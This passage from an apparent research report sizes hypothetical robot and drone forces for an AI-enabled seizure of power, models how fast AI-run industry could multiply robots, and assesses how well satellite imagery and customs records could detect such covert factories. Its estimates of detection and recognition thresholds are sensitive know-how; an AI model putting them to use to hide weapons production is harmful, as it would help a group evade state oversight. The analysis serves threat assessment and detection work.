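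The garrison force would use 1.2 million planetary and 800,000 cycloidal reducers, or 40 per cent of the market for each. Buying that many would drive up prices and leave other customers short. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, since they could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

This limit is looser for quadrupeds, which need fewer reducers. The same supply would be enough for about 750,000 of them, and the garrison force would use 27 per cent of it. Wheeled and tracked robots have no leg joints. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would cut the garrison force's share to 10 per cent. Tesla's Fremont line alone would exceed today's ceiling at full speed, so the company must be counting on new supply. The reducer shortage makes a humanoid garrison very hard to build quickly in 2026, but it is unlikely to last.

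### The capital force's 2,000 robots

The capital force is a hundred times smaller, and none of these limits would stop it. Building its 2,000 robots would take about 2,100 square metres of factory floor for a year, roughly the area of a large supermarket. At the same staffing ratios, the work would require between 8 and 160 people. The robots would use 0.4 per cent of the gear supply.

A builder might not need a factory, because it could buy the robots. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so 2,000 is about five weeks of one company's sales. Quadrupeds would be even easier to buy, since 2,000 is about nine days of the world's 2025 output. Making these machines fight is harder, because they come without weapons or combat software and break down too often. Production models are therefore of little use in judging whether this force is feasible, and an AI that could run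 a robot factory would add little to what a buyer can do today.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out the possibility that robots build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with a third author, discuss that possibility in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect the physical economy to speed up in three stages.

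In the first model, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions would double each worker's output and better management would triple each firm's output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce by joining it. Together, these changes would multiply output roughly tenfold. Only the first two would help a single factory, but their combined sixfold gain would still reduce a workforce of 16,000 to about 2,700.

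In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots make the parts, machines and buildings for more such factories. In the third, nanotechnology, microscopic machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of machines could then double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but nobody has a design for a factory that could reach them.

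The second stage matters most for a robot army, and they estimate its speed in two ways. The first compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note's figures are in billions, evidently by mistake). If all the added value became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

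The weak point is the assumption that existing factories can switch to making different products. Much of what factories make is food, medicine and clothing, and a bakery can't switch to making lathes. Factories also depend on mines, power stations and railways, which the $5.4 trillion leaves out.

The second method estimates how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years, because rapid growth needs new factories and building them quickly is expensive. They then halve that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)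 makes a similar calculation and finds that doubling within months is possible, but only if building factories doesn't cause delays.

This method assumes that money turns into robots as fast as robots earn it, which is the weaker assumption. A robot that has earned $100,000 has paid for a second one, but someone still has to build it, and suppliers have a limited number of gears in 2026. Davidson and Hadshar themselves give this method less weight. They settle on about a year in the main text but end the appendix with "a few years".

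### Binder's input-output model

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deals with the problem of mines and bakeries by tracking the whole supply chain. Every few years the US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses them to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines. The limit comes from a balance that every industry must satisfy:

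output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment needed

A hypothetical economy with one industry needs $1 of equipment to produce $1 of output a year. Of that output, 50 cents goes to inputs and 10 cents to replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining 40 cents buys new equipment, so the economy grows at 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 1.7 years.

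The technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, solves the same balance for 398 industries at once, finding the mix in which all of them can grow together at the highest rate. Binder adds the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and of data centres to control them. He also doubles the equipment needed for mining and allows an average delay of one month for equipment and six for buildings. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at the pace of a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop.

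Binder's calculation is much more thorough than the earlier two, and he considers it conservative because it assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions. Its weakest assumption is that AI can do every job in a mine, a foundry and a building site from the start. The tables cannot show when AI will be able to do this. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to an online forum made the good objection that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

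The yearly doubling also applies to an economy already organised for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than any real country has. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models how the United States could build such an economy. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small, but electricity, which Binder uses as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double once he allows for construction delays. Taking apart offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

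### From 1,000 robots to 200,000

Suppose a group starts with 1,000 robots that can build more of themselves. Reaching 200,000, a 200-fold increase, takes about 7.6 doublings. A company that already had 20,000 robots would need only 3.3. Half of the final force is built during the last doubling, so that period determines how large the factory must be.

| Doubling time | From 1,000 robots | From 20,000 robots | Monthly output in the last doubling | Floor for that output |
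|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7.6 years | 3.3 years | 8,300 | 103,000 m² |
| Six months | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 17,000 | 206,000 m² |
| One month | 7.6 months | 3.3 months | 100,000 | 1.24 million m² |

The floor areas use Denain and Rivière's density, so a faster factory would need less space but just as much material. At 100 kilograms per robot, the last doubling uses 10,000 tonnes of material, or about one 25-tonne lorryload a day if the doubling takes a year and 13 a day if it takes a month.

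Starting from 1,000 robots, only the monthly rate would complete the garrison force within twelve months, and none of the models supports that rate with existing technology. Even the best human-run projects take about six months to build a factory. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as the world makes more of them, which would speed up later doublings. But they think the world's robots would have to double one to five times to double the growth rate. A secret builder's first few thousand robots would barely add to what the industry already makes.

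If its robots doubled in number every year, a group without much money would have to hide them for more than seven years. A rich group would have less reason to wait for its robots to multiply. If it invested $2 billion a year in equipment that reproduced itself at Binder's slower rate, it would have about $2.7 billion worth after one year and $61 billion worth after five. The same investment in ordinary equipment would leave it with $2 billion worth after one year and $10 billion worth after five. Self-reproduction therefore helps a builder who can wait several years much more than one in a hurry, who would do better to spend the money on ordinary factories.

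### Objections to fast growth

Critics of these models often object that rapid growth would use up the best ores. The average copper ore now contains only about 0.5 per cent metal, down from 2 per cent in 1900. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth little. Oil is the exception, and replacing fossil fuels would stretch the doubling time towards two years. The objection hardly matters for a robot army, since the garrison force weighs only about 20,000 tonnes and the world mines 23 million tonnes of copper a year. It would matter to a builder who tried to avoid suppliers altogether, who would need a small copy of most of Binder's 398 industries.

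Machine tools are a more immediate problem. Binder agrees that the tools for making robots are in short supply, but in his model toolmakers can expand within months because machinery is a small part of the present economy and can draw resources from other sectors. That argument works for a government or a booming market that can redirect a country's industry, but a private group has to wait for tools or outbid other buyers.

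Computer chips are the subject of a similar dispute. One commenter on the first part of Binder's series thinks chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, could plausibly hold up the whole expansion. Binder answers that they wouldn't, because chips account for too small a share of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he admits he hasn't studied them in detail. The robots themselves need only a tiny share of the world's chips, so the dispute matters mainly for the AI that would run them.

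The strongest evidence against fast growth comes from Tesla. It has the money, the building and most of the production line for its Optimus robot, but still can't produce it at scale. The design keeps changing, the custom gears may not be reliable enough, and Musk says Tesla has to make sure that the robots don't wear out after a month. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and 易 reports Musk's remark that the weakest link in the supply chain sets the pace. Planning can't eliminate the time needed to qualify a part, which means proving that it will last. AI can predict which gear will fail, but the maker still has to run the gear to check the prediction.

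Some of these problems wouldn't matter to a private army. Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for crude hardware, letting simple grippers do precise work. A robot guard also doesn't need delicate fingers. The capital force might have to last only a few days, so robots that wore out in a month would be good enough, but the garrison force would have to work for years. At the monthly breakdown rate Tesla fears, its 200,000 robots would have to be replaced twelve times a year.

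Testing takes robots as well as time. Tesla's cars collect data on the streets, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them solely to practise tasks. That is five to ten times the number in the whole capital force. A later builder could perhaps buy or copy software trained on other companies' robots, but that software would cover factory and household work rather than fighting.

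Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because if people still had to do one task in 20, the existing workforce could support 20 times the output. By the same reasoning, a plant that now employs 16,000 people would still need 800, which is a lot of people who would have to keep quiet about it.

### What automation shrinks, and what it doesn't

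Based on Binder's figures, replacing the workforce of a single robot plant with 16,000 workers would take roughly 4,000 robots and 120 servers. He assumes that one robot draws 1 kilowatt and replaces about four full-time workers, and that one server draws 12 kilowatts and provides enough computing to replace about 130 workers.

| Garrison force, built in a year | Plant run by people | Automated plant |
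|---|---|---|
| Workers | 800 to 16,000 | 40 to 800, if people keep one task in 20 |
| Floor | 206,000 m² | About 100,000 m², if the first plant ran 80 hours a week |
| Materials | 20,000 tonnes | 20,400 tonnes, including the robot workers |
| Average power at the plant | 23 MW | 28 MW |

The workforce shrinks most, which also reduces the number of people who could leak the secret. Running continuously allows some one-time reduction in floor space. The site would shrink more than the factory building because car parks, canteens and dormitories would disappear too. Material and power use rise slightly because the robot workers also have to be built and run.

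Automation saves time mainly in planning, hiring and training. It can also speed up construction by using crews that work around the clock, and Binder thinks factories might then be built in three to six months. But a builder who used the time saved to finish sooner would need a larger plant, as the monthly doubling in the earlier table shows.

Running the finished army may add more to the footprint than building it does. Binder's central assumption is that matching a human brain takes a thirtieth of a server. If each of the 200,000 robots needed that much computing around the clock, the garrison force would require about 6,700 servers, which would cost $2.8 billion with their data centre and draw 80 megawatts. That would add 70 per cent to the $4 billion cost of the robots. But the estimate behind this assumption spans four orders of magnitude, and a guard may need much less intelligence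 than a person has. Russian drones use small, cheap computers, though steering into a target is far simpler than policing a crowd.

If Binder is right, the biggest change would be that robots and robot factories become common. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation, and a garrison force of 200,000 would then be 1 per cent of them. The force would weigh as much as before, but a plant large enough to build it would be ordinary. Governments would have robots too, so an army that could coerce a state in 2026 might by then be too small to do so. A group that already controlled a large part of the robot industry would be best placed to use such growth, and it would not need to hide its factories.

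## What satellites can see and what they can recognise

A group that doesn't already control a robot industry needs a site for its factory. Commercial satellites now photograph almost all of the world's land every day, and nearly any building large enough to be a factory appears in those pictures. It is much harder to tell from above what is being made inside.

### Optical, radar and thermal satellites

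Three figures describe what a satellite fleet can do. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Revisit time is how long the fleet takes to return to the same place. Coverage is the area it can photograph in a day. Finer resolution usually means less coverage. The Polar Geospatial Center at the University of Minnesota lists a resolution of 34 centimetres for the WorldView Legion satellites when they point straight down, but they photograph a strip only 10 kilometres across.

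Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Vantor, the American company that operates WorldView Legion, has ten satellites that can return to a place up to 15 times a day. They collect more than 3.5 million square kilometres of 30-centimetre imagery daily. At that rate, photographing all the world's land once would take about six weeks, even without clouds. Planet, another American company, collects up to 300 million square kilometres a day, about twice the world's land area, but at a resolution of 3 metres, according to NASA.

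Korda (2026), who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, gives more generous figures in *Eyes in the Sky*, writing that several providers can reach 25 centimetres or better and that others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. However, Planet's 50-centimetre satellites photograph only chosen places, so 3 metres is the safer figure for daily global coverage. Vantor expects to have a fleet with 40-centimetre resolution for frequent monitoring in 2027 and another with 20-centimetre resolution in 2029, according to Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets*.

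Radar satellites send out pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The Finnish company ICEYE (2026) had launched 76 of them by July 2026, some for governments, and offers a resolution as fine as 16 centimetres. Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, report that the satellites revisit any place on Earth five to ten times a day. Analysts can also compare radar images taken from the same flight path to find very small changes in the ground. In an example from Korda, an ordinary photograph shows only a road leading into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something, possibly construction or heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between two dates.

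The thermal satellite HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu put into commercial service in June 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and works day and night, according to SatNews (2026). SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image that showed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. An assembly hall gives off much less heat than a refinery. On the earlier estimates, the campaign force's plant would draw an average of 7 megawatts across 107,000 square metres, or about 65 watts per square metre, while the midday sun delivers up to about 1,000. The warmth might stand out on a cold night, since ESA lists the sensitivity of SatVu's previous satellite as better than 2 degrees. It would show only that somebody was using the building, as it would for any heated warehouse.

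| Satellites | Type | Resolution | Revisit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor | Optical | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day | 3.5 million km² a day |
| Planet, SkySat fleet | Optical | 50 cm | Several times a day | Chosen places |
| Planet, Dove fleet | Optical | 3 m | Nearly every day | Up to 300 million km² a day |
| Sentinel-2, a free European service | Optical | 10 m | 5 to 10 days | Global |
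| ICEYE | Radar | From 16 cm | 5 to 10 times a day | Chosen places |
| SatVu | Thermal | 3.5 m | 1 to 2 days (previous satellite) | 200 images a day (previous satellite) |

A fleet can achieve these revisit rates over places that a customer has asked about, but other places get far fewer sharp pictures. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues gave the usual interval between WorldView images as one to six months in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (2023). A factory that nobody suspects may therefore be photographed every day at 3-metre resolution but only a few times a year at 30 to 50 centimetres.

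### The size test

Wing's planned 1,400-square-metre plant in Texas is the smallest factory described so far. It would cover about 155 pixels at 3-metre resolution and about 15,500 at 30-centimetre resolution. If the building were square, it would be 12 pixels wide in the daily 3-metre images, which is enough to see it and notice its construction.

| Production space | Floor (m²) | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 30 cm |
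|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid force | 70 | Under 1 | 8 | 780 |
| Wing's plant | 1,400 | 14 | 155 | 15,500 |
| Capital force, drones and robots | 2,800 | 28 | 310 | 31,000 |
| Campaign force, core halls | 107,000 | 1,070 | 11,900 | 1.2 million |
| Garrison force | 206,000 | 2,060 | 22,900 | 2.3 million |

These counts assume the factory fills a single-storey building of its own. The raid force's 70-square-metre factory would more likely be a room in a larger building, and a satellite would see only that building's roof.

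The machines are visible only outdoors. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a Shahed-type drone parked in a yard would be about 12 pixels long and 8 wide, enough for an analyst to make out its shape. With 3-metre pixels it would be a single pixel, and a small FPV drone would fill only one or two even in the sharpest images. Analysts therefore usually have to recognise a drone factory by its surroundings.

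### Signs around the Yelabuga factory

The Yelabuga plant is the best test of what satellites can see and recognise, because Bermudez and colleagues used years of satellite images to date the changes around it. They think regular production was under way by September 2023.

| Sign | When it appeared | Relation to regular production |
|---|---|---|
| Seven housing blocks | May 2021 to May 2022 | Finished 16 months before |
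| Paving and lorries bringing equipment | August 2022 | 13 months before |
| Eight dormitories | April 2022 to April 2023 | Finished 5 months before |
| Metal netting over the roofs, against drones | June to July 2023 | 2 months before |
| Covered walkway between the two halls | August 2023 | 1 month before |
| Security wall | Summer to September 2023 | Finished as production began |
| Covered walkways to outlying buildings | July to November 2024 | 10 to 14 months after |
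| Two housing projects, up to 78 blocks | From early 2025 | 17 months after |
| Earth-covered magazine | By September 2025 | 2 years after |

The earliest signs could have come from almost any business. Workers began the first housing blocks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and every new factory needs paving and deliveries. Anti-drone netting is a much stronger clue, but it went up when low-level assembly may already have been starting. The magazine, an earth-covered concrete store of about 36 by 23 metres, is the strongest sign of weapons, and Bermudez and colleagues think it may hold warheads. It appeared when the plant had already been supplying the war for two years.

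An observer who recognised the factory from its netting and wall would still have had some warning, because a newly opened plant has not yet built a force. Yelabuga took until about the end of August 2024 to complete its first 6,000 drones. Proof of explosives would have come far too late to provide this warning.

Even this record overstates what satellites can recognise, because the analysts knew where to look. Open reports had already identified the factory, and Bermudez and colleagues worked outwards from its two halls. They judged other buildings partly by whether covered walkways or walls joined them to the halls, a clue that depended on knowing what the halls were for. They linked 14 of about 91 facilities in the economic zone to drones this way.

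Two large buildings just east of the halls show how long a converted site can go unrecognised. They had been there since 2019, and images through late 2024 showed no specific sign of drone production in them. When netting began to go up over them in November 2025, Bermudez and colleagues judged it more likely than not that the buildings now played a significant part in production. The analysts could not explain several other changes, including canopies that appeared beside one hall in 2024 and disappeared within weeks. They also acknowledge that images alone cannot confirm how many drones the plant makes, or which types.

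The Alabuga zone grew by 340 hectares between May 2025 and May 2026, and work began on another 450 hectares in April, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*. Growth like that is obvious from space, but it doesn't show what the zone is for, because a zone making cars or fertiliser could grow just as fast.

Yelabuga was also a wartime factory under threat of air attack, and Russia put up netting because Ukraine knew its location. A private builder in a country at peace would have no such reason to protect its roof, so an observer could not count on seeing the signs that distinguished Yelabuga a few months before regular production began.

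### Searching for new construction

People cannot study every new building in the world, so a general search has to be largely automatic. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the SMART programme to develop software that finds heavy construction in satellite images. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the software had to find building projects larger than 8,000 square metres, measured across the whole site rather than just the building. The programme measured the share of real projects found (the probability of detection) and the number of false finds per unit of area (the false-alarm rate).

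Even a system with a perfect score on this test could not pick out a weapons factory, because the programme put factories, warehouses, power plants and ports in one industrial category. An analyst would receive a long list of building sites. In sample regions totalling about 183,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Syria, the programme's labellers marked more than 28,500 projects. They had meant to label more stages of construction, but people could not reliably tell the finer stages apart in the available pictures.

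*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one system built for the programme. The system looks for possible construction sites at 10-metre resolution, discards any smaller than 7,200 square metres and checks the rest at 2-metre resolution. Its scores improved over 18 months, including on regions that the developers had not seen. Kitware, which developed the system, reports in *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* that it beat its targets for detecting construction.

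This design is slow. For the first search, the software merges all the pictures from each type of satellite into one image per year, which helps to remove clouds and passing changes. Russia completed the shell of one Yelabuga building in three months, so the search might report a new hall only after its shell was complete. BlackSky, another company in the programme, searches faster. According to Space Daily, it analyses more than 30 million square kilometres a month for the US government, about a fifth of the world's land.

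### Telling one kind of building from another

Software recognises targets well when they all look alike. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a detector trained to find fracking wells. In a test in North Dakota, the detector found 90 per cent of the wells (a recall of 0.90), and 85 per cent of its finds were real (a precision of 0.85). The detector then searched 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours on one graphics processor and reported 3,200 wells. If its precision was the same there, about 480 of them were mistakes.

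Some factories also have features that software can learn to recognise. *Aperture* (2026) introduces a set of 800 industrial sites for testing recognition, and explains that steel and power plants suit the task because the same working parts recur. A blast furnace or a cooling tower shows what the plant does. A drone assembly hall is harder to identify because its roof, loading bays and car park look much like those of a furniture warehouse.

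The range of results in a newer test fits this explanation. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven image models could sort infrastructure by type in more than 18,000 satellite images. The models were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best model averaged 57.9 per cent over ten types. Scores were 85.3 per cent for airports and 77.6 per cent for data centres, but between 27.5 and 46.2 per cent for many types of power facility.

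None of the types was a factory, and the task was easier than a real search because every image had a known facility at its centre. But sharper images than the 10-metre ones used might raise the scores. Guthrie and colleagues left waterworks out of the results because their designs vary so much between regions that they have no consistent appearance at that scale. Drone factories, which range from a rented workshop to the halls at Yelabuga, probably vary at least as much.

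Better AI should help combine many weak clues over time. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* that the main gap is now in understanding what activity is under way, rather than in noticing change. They are building a model to infer from a series of dated images, for example, that a finished building is probably a data centre. Their paper describes the data and method but reports no test results. Even a much better model would need evidence in the images, though, and the roof of a drone factory may give no indication of what is under it.

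### False alarms

Recognition is much harder when targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 factories and one of them is building a hostile force. A classifier detects the hostile factory 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 1,000 innocent factories, so a flagged factory has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being hostile. Even with ten hostile factories, the chance would be below one in 100. With only one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 110,000 for a flagged factory to be as likely hostile as innocent.

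The rarer a target is, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) studies a working satellite service whose software looks for a type of underwater wave in radar images and sends its finds to experts. The software's alarms were correct 79 per cent of the time on a test set where half the images contained a wave, but only 19 per cent of the time in real use, where about one image in 20 does. Making the software more cautious cut the number of false alarms by three quarters, but also reduced the share of waves it found from 96 to 82 per cent. A retrained version was correct in 79 per cent of its alarms in real use, though it found only 67 per cent of the waves. A hostile factory would be thousands of times rarer than these waves.

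A government could check a thousand false alarms on its own territory. Twenty inspectors who each visited one factory a day would finish in 50 working days, well within the year that each benchmark allows for building the force. The feasibility of inspection depends more on how often the government would have to repeat it. If the classifier ran every month and made new mistakes each time, it would produce 12,000 false alarms a year. If it kept flagging the same odd-looking buildings, inspectors could clear them once. Either way, they would still have to distinguish a hostile drone factory from a civilian one once inside.

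The government could also check only new factories. If 2,000 of the 100,000 factories were new, this would produce about 20 false alarms, but it would miss any hostile group working in an older building.

A tip narrows the search much further. In 2021 Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a short video from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres, where inflatable domes covered new silos. Although the domes were partly meant to hide the silos from satellites, Korda and other researchers looked for similar domes and within a month had found three more fields with room for 320 silos.

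Few drone factories would have such a distinctive feature, but a tip from an insider could point to a handful of addresses. If analysts ran the classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on ten suspected sites instead of 100,000, it would usually raise no false alarms.

### A threshold for detection and one for recognition

A reasonable estimate is that satellite monitoring can detect a new building within a year if its site covers at least 8,000 square metres or so. If the building covers half the site, the hall would be about 4,000 square metres. SMART's designers chose 8,000 square metres as the minimum size to count, so the real limit could be lower. A roof of 1,000 square metres covers about 110 pixels in the daily images with 3-metre pixels, and software that searched those images might find it within weeks. Cloud or dense surrounding construction could raise the threshold, which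 could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000 square metres. The threshold doesn't apply to a factory in an existing building, because satellites could notice only changes outside, such as more lorries or a warmer roof.

The recognition threshold is far less certain. The original halls at Yelabuga covered 76,000 square metres, and analysts who already knew about them could see protective measures at about the time production began. Without a tip, a working threshold might be 100,000 square metres, and only for a site with visible defences or an explosives store. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A small plant beside an explosives store might attract attention, and a robot factory of a million square metres could pass for a car plant. If a hall has no visible defences or explosives store, analysts may be unable to tell its purpose from images alone, whatever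 its size.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check that nobody is secretly training or running large AI systems. It similarly lists satellite images among the less robust methods, which could support stronger ones such as whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices on chips. The targets of these checks include hidden data centres, which Guthrie and colleagues' models recognised more easily than most other facilities.

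## What customs and procurement records reveal

Customs records can show what a factory's owner imported to use under the roof visible in satellite images. When goods cross a border, the importer or its agent files a declaration. It normally names the sender and receiver, describes the goods and gives their tariff code, quantity, value and country of origin. Governments add up the declarations and publish monthly totals for each code and partner country.

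The published totals leave out company names. To identify a buyer, analysts need individual shipment records, which some governments release or sell and many others keep confidential.

### How tariff codes hide small flows

Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of just over 5,000 product groups, each with a six-digit code. Countries can add digits to divide a group further. Since 2022 the system has had a separate heading for unmanned aircraft, but drone motors, batteries and cameras imported separately usually fall under the same codes as other motors, batteries and cameras.

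Suppose a country imports 20 million small electric motors a year under one customs code, and the monthly total normally varies by 5 per cent, or about 83,000 motors (these numbers are invented). Spread over a year, the capital force's 80,000 motors would add about 6,700 a month, far too few to notice, while the garrison force's four million would raise the monthly total by a fifth. Shipment records might reveal even the smaller order if all 80,000 motors went to a new company with no products on sale.

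Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with broad codes. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and two American national laboratories, covers 17 goods with nuclear uses. For each one, the atlas first estimates the probability that trade under a given code is the item on the control list. These estimates help map world trade, but they can't show whether a particular shipment contains the controlled item.

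### Chinese parts in Russian drones

Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its trading partners still report their side of the trade. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) used these "mirror" statistics to rebuild Russia's trade totals and found that about 58 per cent of its imports in the first four months of 2026 came from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) used Chinese customs data to show that China was sending Russia more than $300 million a month of goods that Western governments and Japan considered high priorities for export control. By comparison, the capital force's machines would cost an average of under $5 million a month.

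China Russia Report's *PRC ramps up drone component shipments to Russia* estimates Russia's drone battery imports by subtracting other uses from the total. Russia imported $327 million of lithium-ion batteries from China in 2024. The 17,805 electric cars Russians bought could account for about $92 million of that. The newsletter argues that grid storage and consumer electronics needed few imported cells, so most of the remaining $235 million probably went to drones.

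The direction seems right, but the remainder looks too large. At the car-battery price the newsletter uses, about $115 per kilowatt-hour, $235 million would buy about two million kilowatt-hours. That is enough for ten million small drones if each carries 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Vladimir Putin said Russian troops received about 1.5 million drones that year. Drone batteries cost more than car batteries, which narrows the gap, but power tools, scooters and backup supplies probably also account for some of the total.

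Optical fibre exports gave a much clearer signal. Some FPV drones trail a fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so jamming can't cut the link. DroneXL (2025), citing a Washington Post analysis of Chinese customs data, reports that China exported 119,000 miles of fibre-optic cable to Russia in May 2025, 130,000 in June and 328,000 in August. The August total would supply about 26,000 drones with 20 kilometres each. China sent Ukraine only 72 miles that month. Ukraine was flying far more fibre-optic drones than 72 miles of cable could supply, so trade data for one pair of countries can miss most of what a buyer receives.

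Russia's optical fibre imports reached 10.5 per cent of world production in 2025, after never exceeding 1 per cent in earlier years, according to The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?*. Part of the increase had a civilian explanation, because imports also had to replace the output of Russia's own fibre plant, which had stopped production after Ukrainian drone attacks. An autonomous force would not cause such a rise in imports, because its drones would not need fibre to connect them to a pilot.

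Shipment records let investigators name buyers. The trade-data company Sayari found that one Russian firm, Rustakt, imported more than $577 million of engines, batteries and electronic parts from China between July 2023 and December 2024, according to UATV's *China Expands Exports of Drone Components to Russia Despite Sanctions*. The European Union did not sanction Rustakt until December 2024. By then, the firm's imports were worth about ten times the cost of the whole capital force.

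Other investigations produced far lower totals. Babel's *China sold over $60 million worth of drone parts to Russia* describes how The Telegraph used Sayari's data to identify 97 Chinese suppliers over two years. UNITED24 Media reports that The Wall Street Journal counted at least $63 million worth of goods sent directly to sanctioned Russian companies in 2023 and 2024. The totals evidently depend on which buyers and goods the investigators included.

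The Telegraph traced £10.7 million (about $14 million) to firms linked to drone production at Alabuga. Engines for Yelabuga's first 6,000 drones would have cost about $80 million at the advertised Chinese price. The records therefore captured only a small part of what the plant bought, unless it paid far less or got most of its engines elsewhere.

Some shipments came to light only through documents outside trade databases. Reuters' *Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) relied on contracts, invoices, customs papers and three European security officials. The engines went to the Izhevsk company that makes the Garpiya attack drone. The Insider notes that Reuters gave no total for the shipments, but the company planned to deliver more than 6,000 drones in 2025 and so needed at least that many engines.

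Meduza's *China secretly supplied 46 tons of drone-production materials to Russia* (2026) describes a similar case. Politico and The Telegraph reviewed shipping documents for a raw material used to make carbon fibre, which the sender had declared as civilian goods. The material would fit in two lorries, but Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn't start the war*, writes that it was enough for about 1,300 attack drones. Russia launched that many in less than two weeks in late 2025.

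| Flow | Size | Time before exposure or sanctions | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries to Russia, 2024 | $327 million, including civilian use | About half a year after the year ended | Export statistics minus estimated civilian use | China Russia Report |
| Fibre to Russia, August 2025 | 328,000 miles | About six weeks | Export statistics | DroneXL |
| Parts to Rustakt, from July 2023 | $577 million | 17 months until EU sanctions | Shipment records | UATV |
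| Engines to Izhevsk, after sanctions of October 2024 | No published total | About nine months | Company documents and officials | Reuters |
| Carbon-fibre material | 46 tonnes | Not published | Shipping documents | Meduza |

In all these cases, the investigators already knew that Russia was at war and building drones, so they could infer what the imports were for. A customs record can show that a company received 10,000 motors, but not what it did with them. In a country at peace, an analyst who saw a surge in fibre imports would probably think first of a broadband project.

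Investigators may learn little even from the buyer's name. The Insider found that trade databases often list intermediaries and logistics firms instead of the companies that made or sold the goods. Investigators then need company registers or other documents to find out who is behind the order.

### The C4ADS pilot

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), two American non-profits, tested whether public shipment records could expose unsuspected buyers. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports that searching by the tariff codes of controlled goods helped little because the codes were too broad, and that following relationships between companies worked better.

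The analysts began with companies that governments had already accused of buying for a nuclear programme. They listed every foreign supplier of those companies, then looked for other firms in the same country that used the same suppliers. In Pakistan, they used 55 known companies and 36,000 shipments to identify 3,080 new companies of concern. During the research, the US government added at least six of the new companies to its Entity List of foreign buyers subject to special export restrictions.

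The non-profits then tried to automate the work. One program used details such as addresses and trading partners, as well as names, to recognise known companies whose names were spelled inconsistently. It found up to twice as many of their shipments as an ordinary name search. In one weekly batch, it picked 46 of 6,179 shipments for review. Analysts checked them in about an hour and found two false positives. They circulated a report within two days of the suspicious cargo's arrival.

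That program was poor at finding new companies, so the team also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a record and then reconstruct it. The team excluded shipments by companies with reported links to weapons programmes from the training data. When the network processed all the records, it reconstructed unfamiliar kinds of trade badly, and analysts investigated the worst cases. They obtained 50 leads from 4.3 million rows, and the US government later listed at least four of the companies. One lead, a firm half an hour from an enrichment site, had bought lathes, valves and measuring devices but had no recorded trade with any company that the analysts already suspected.

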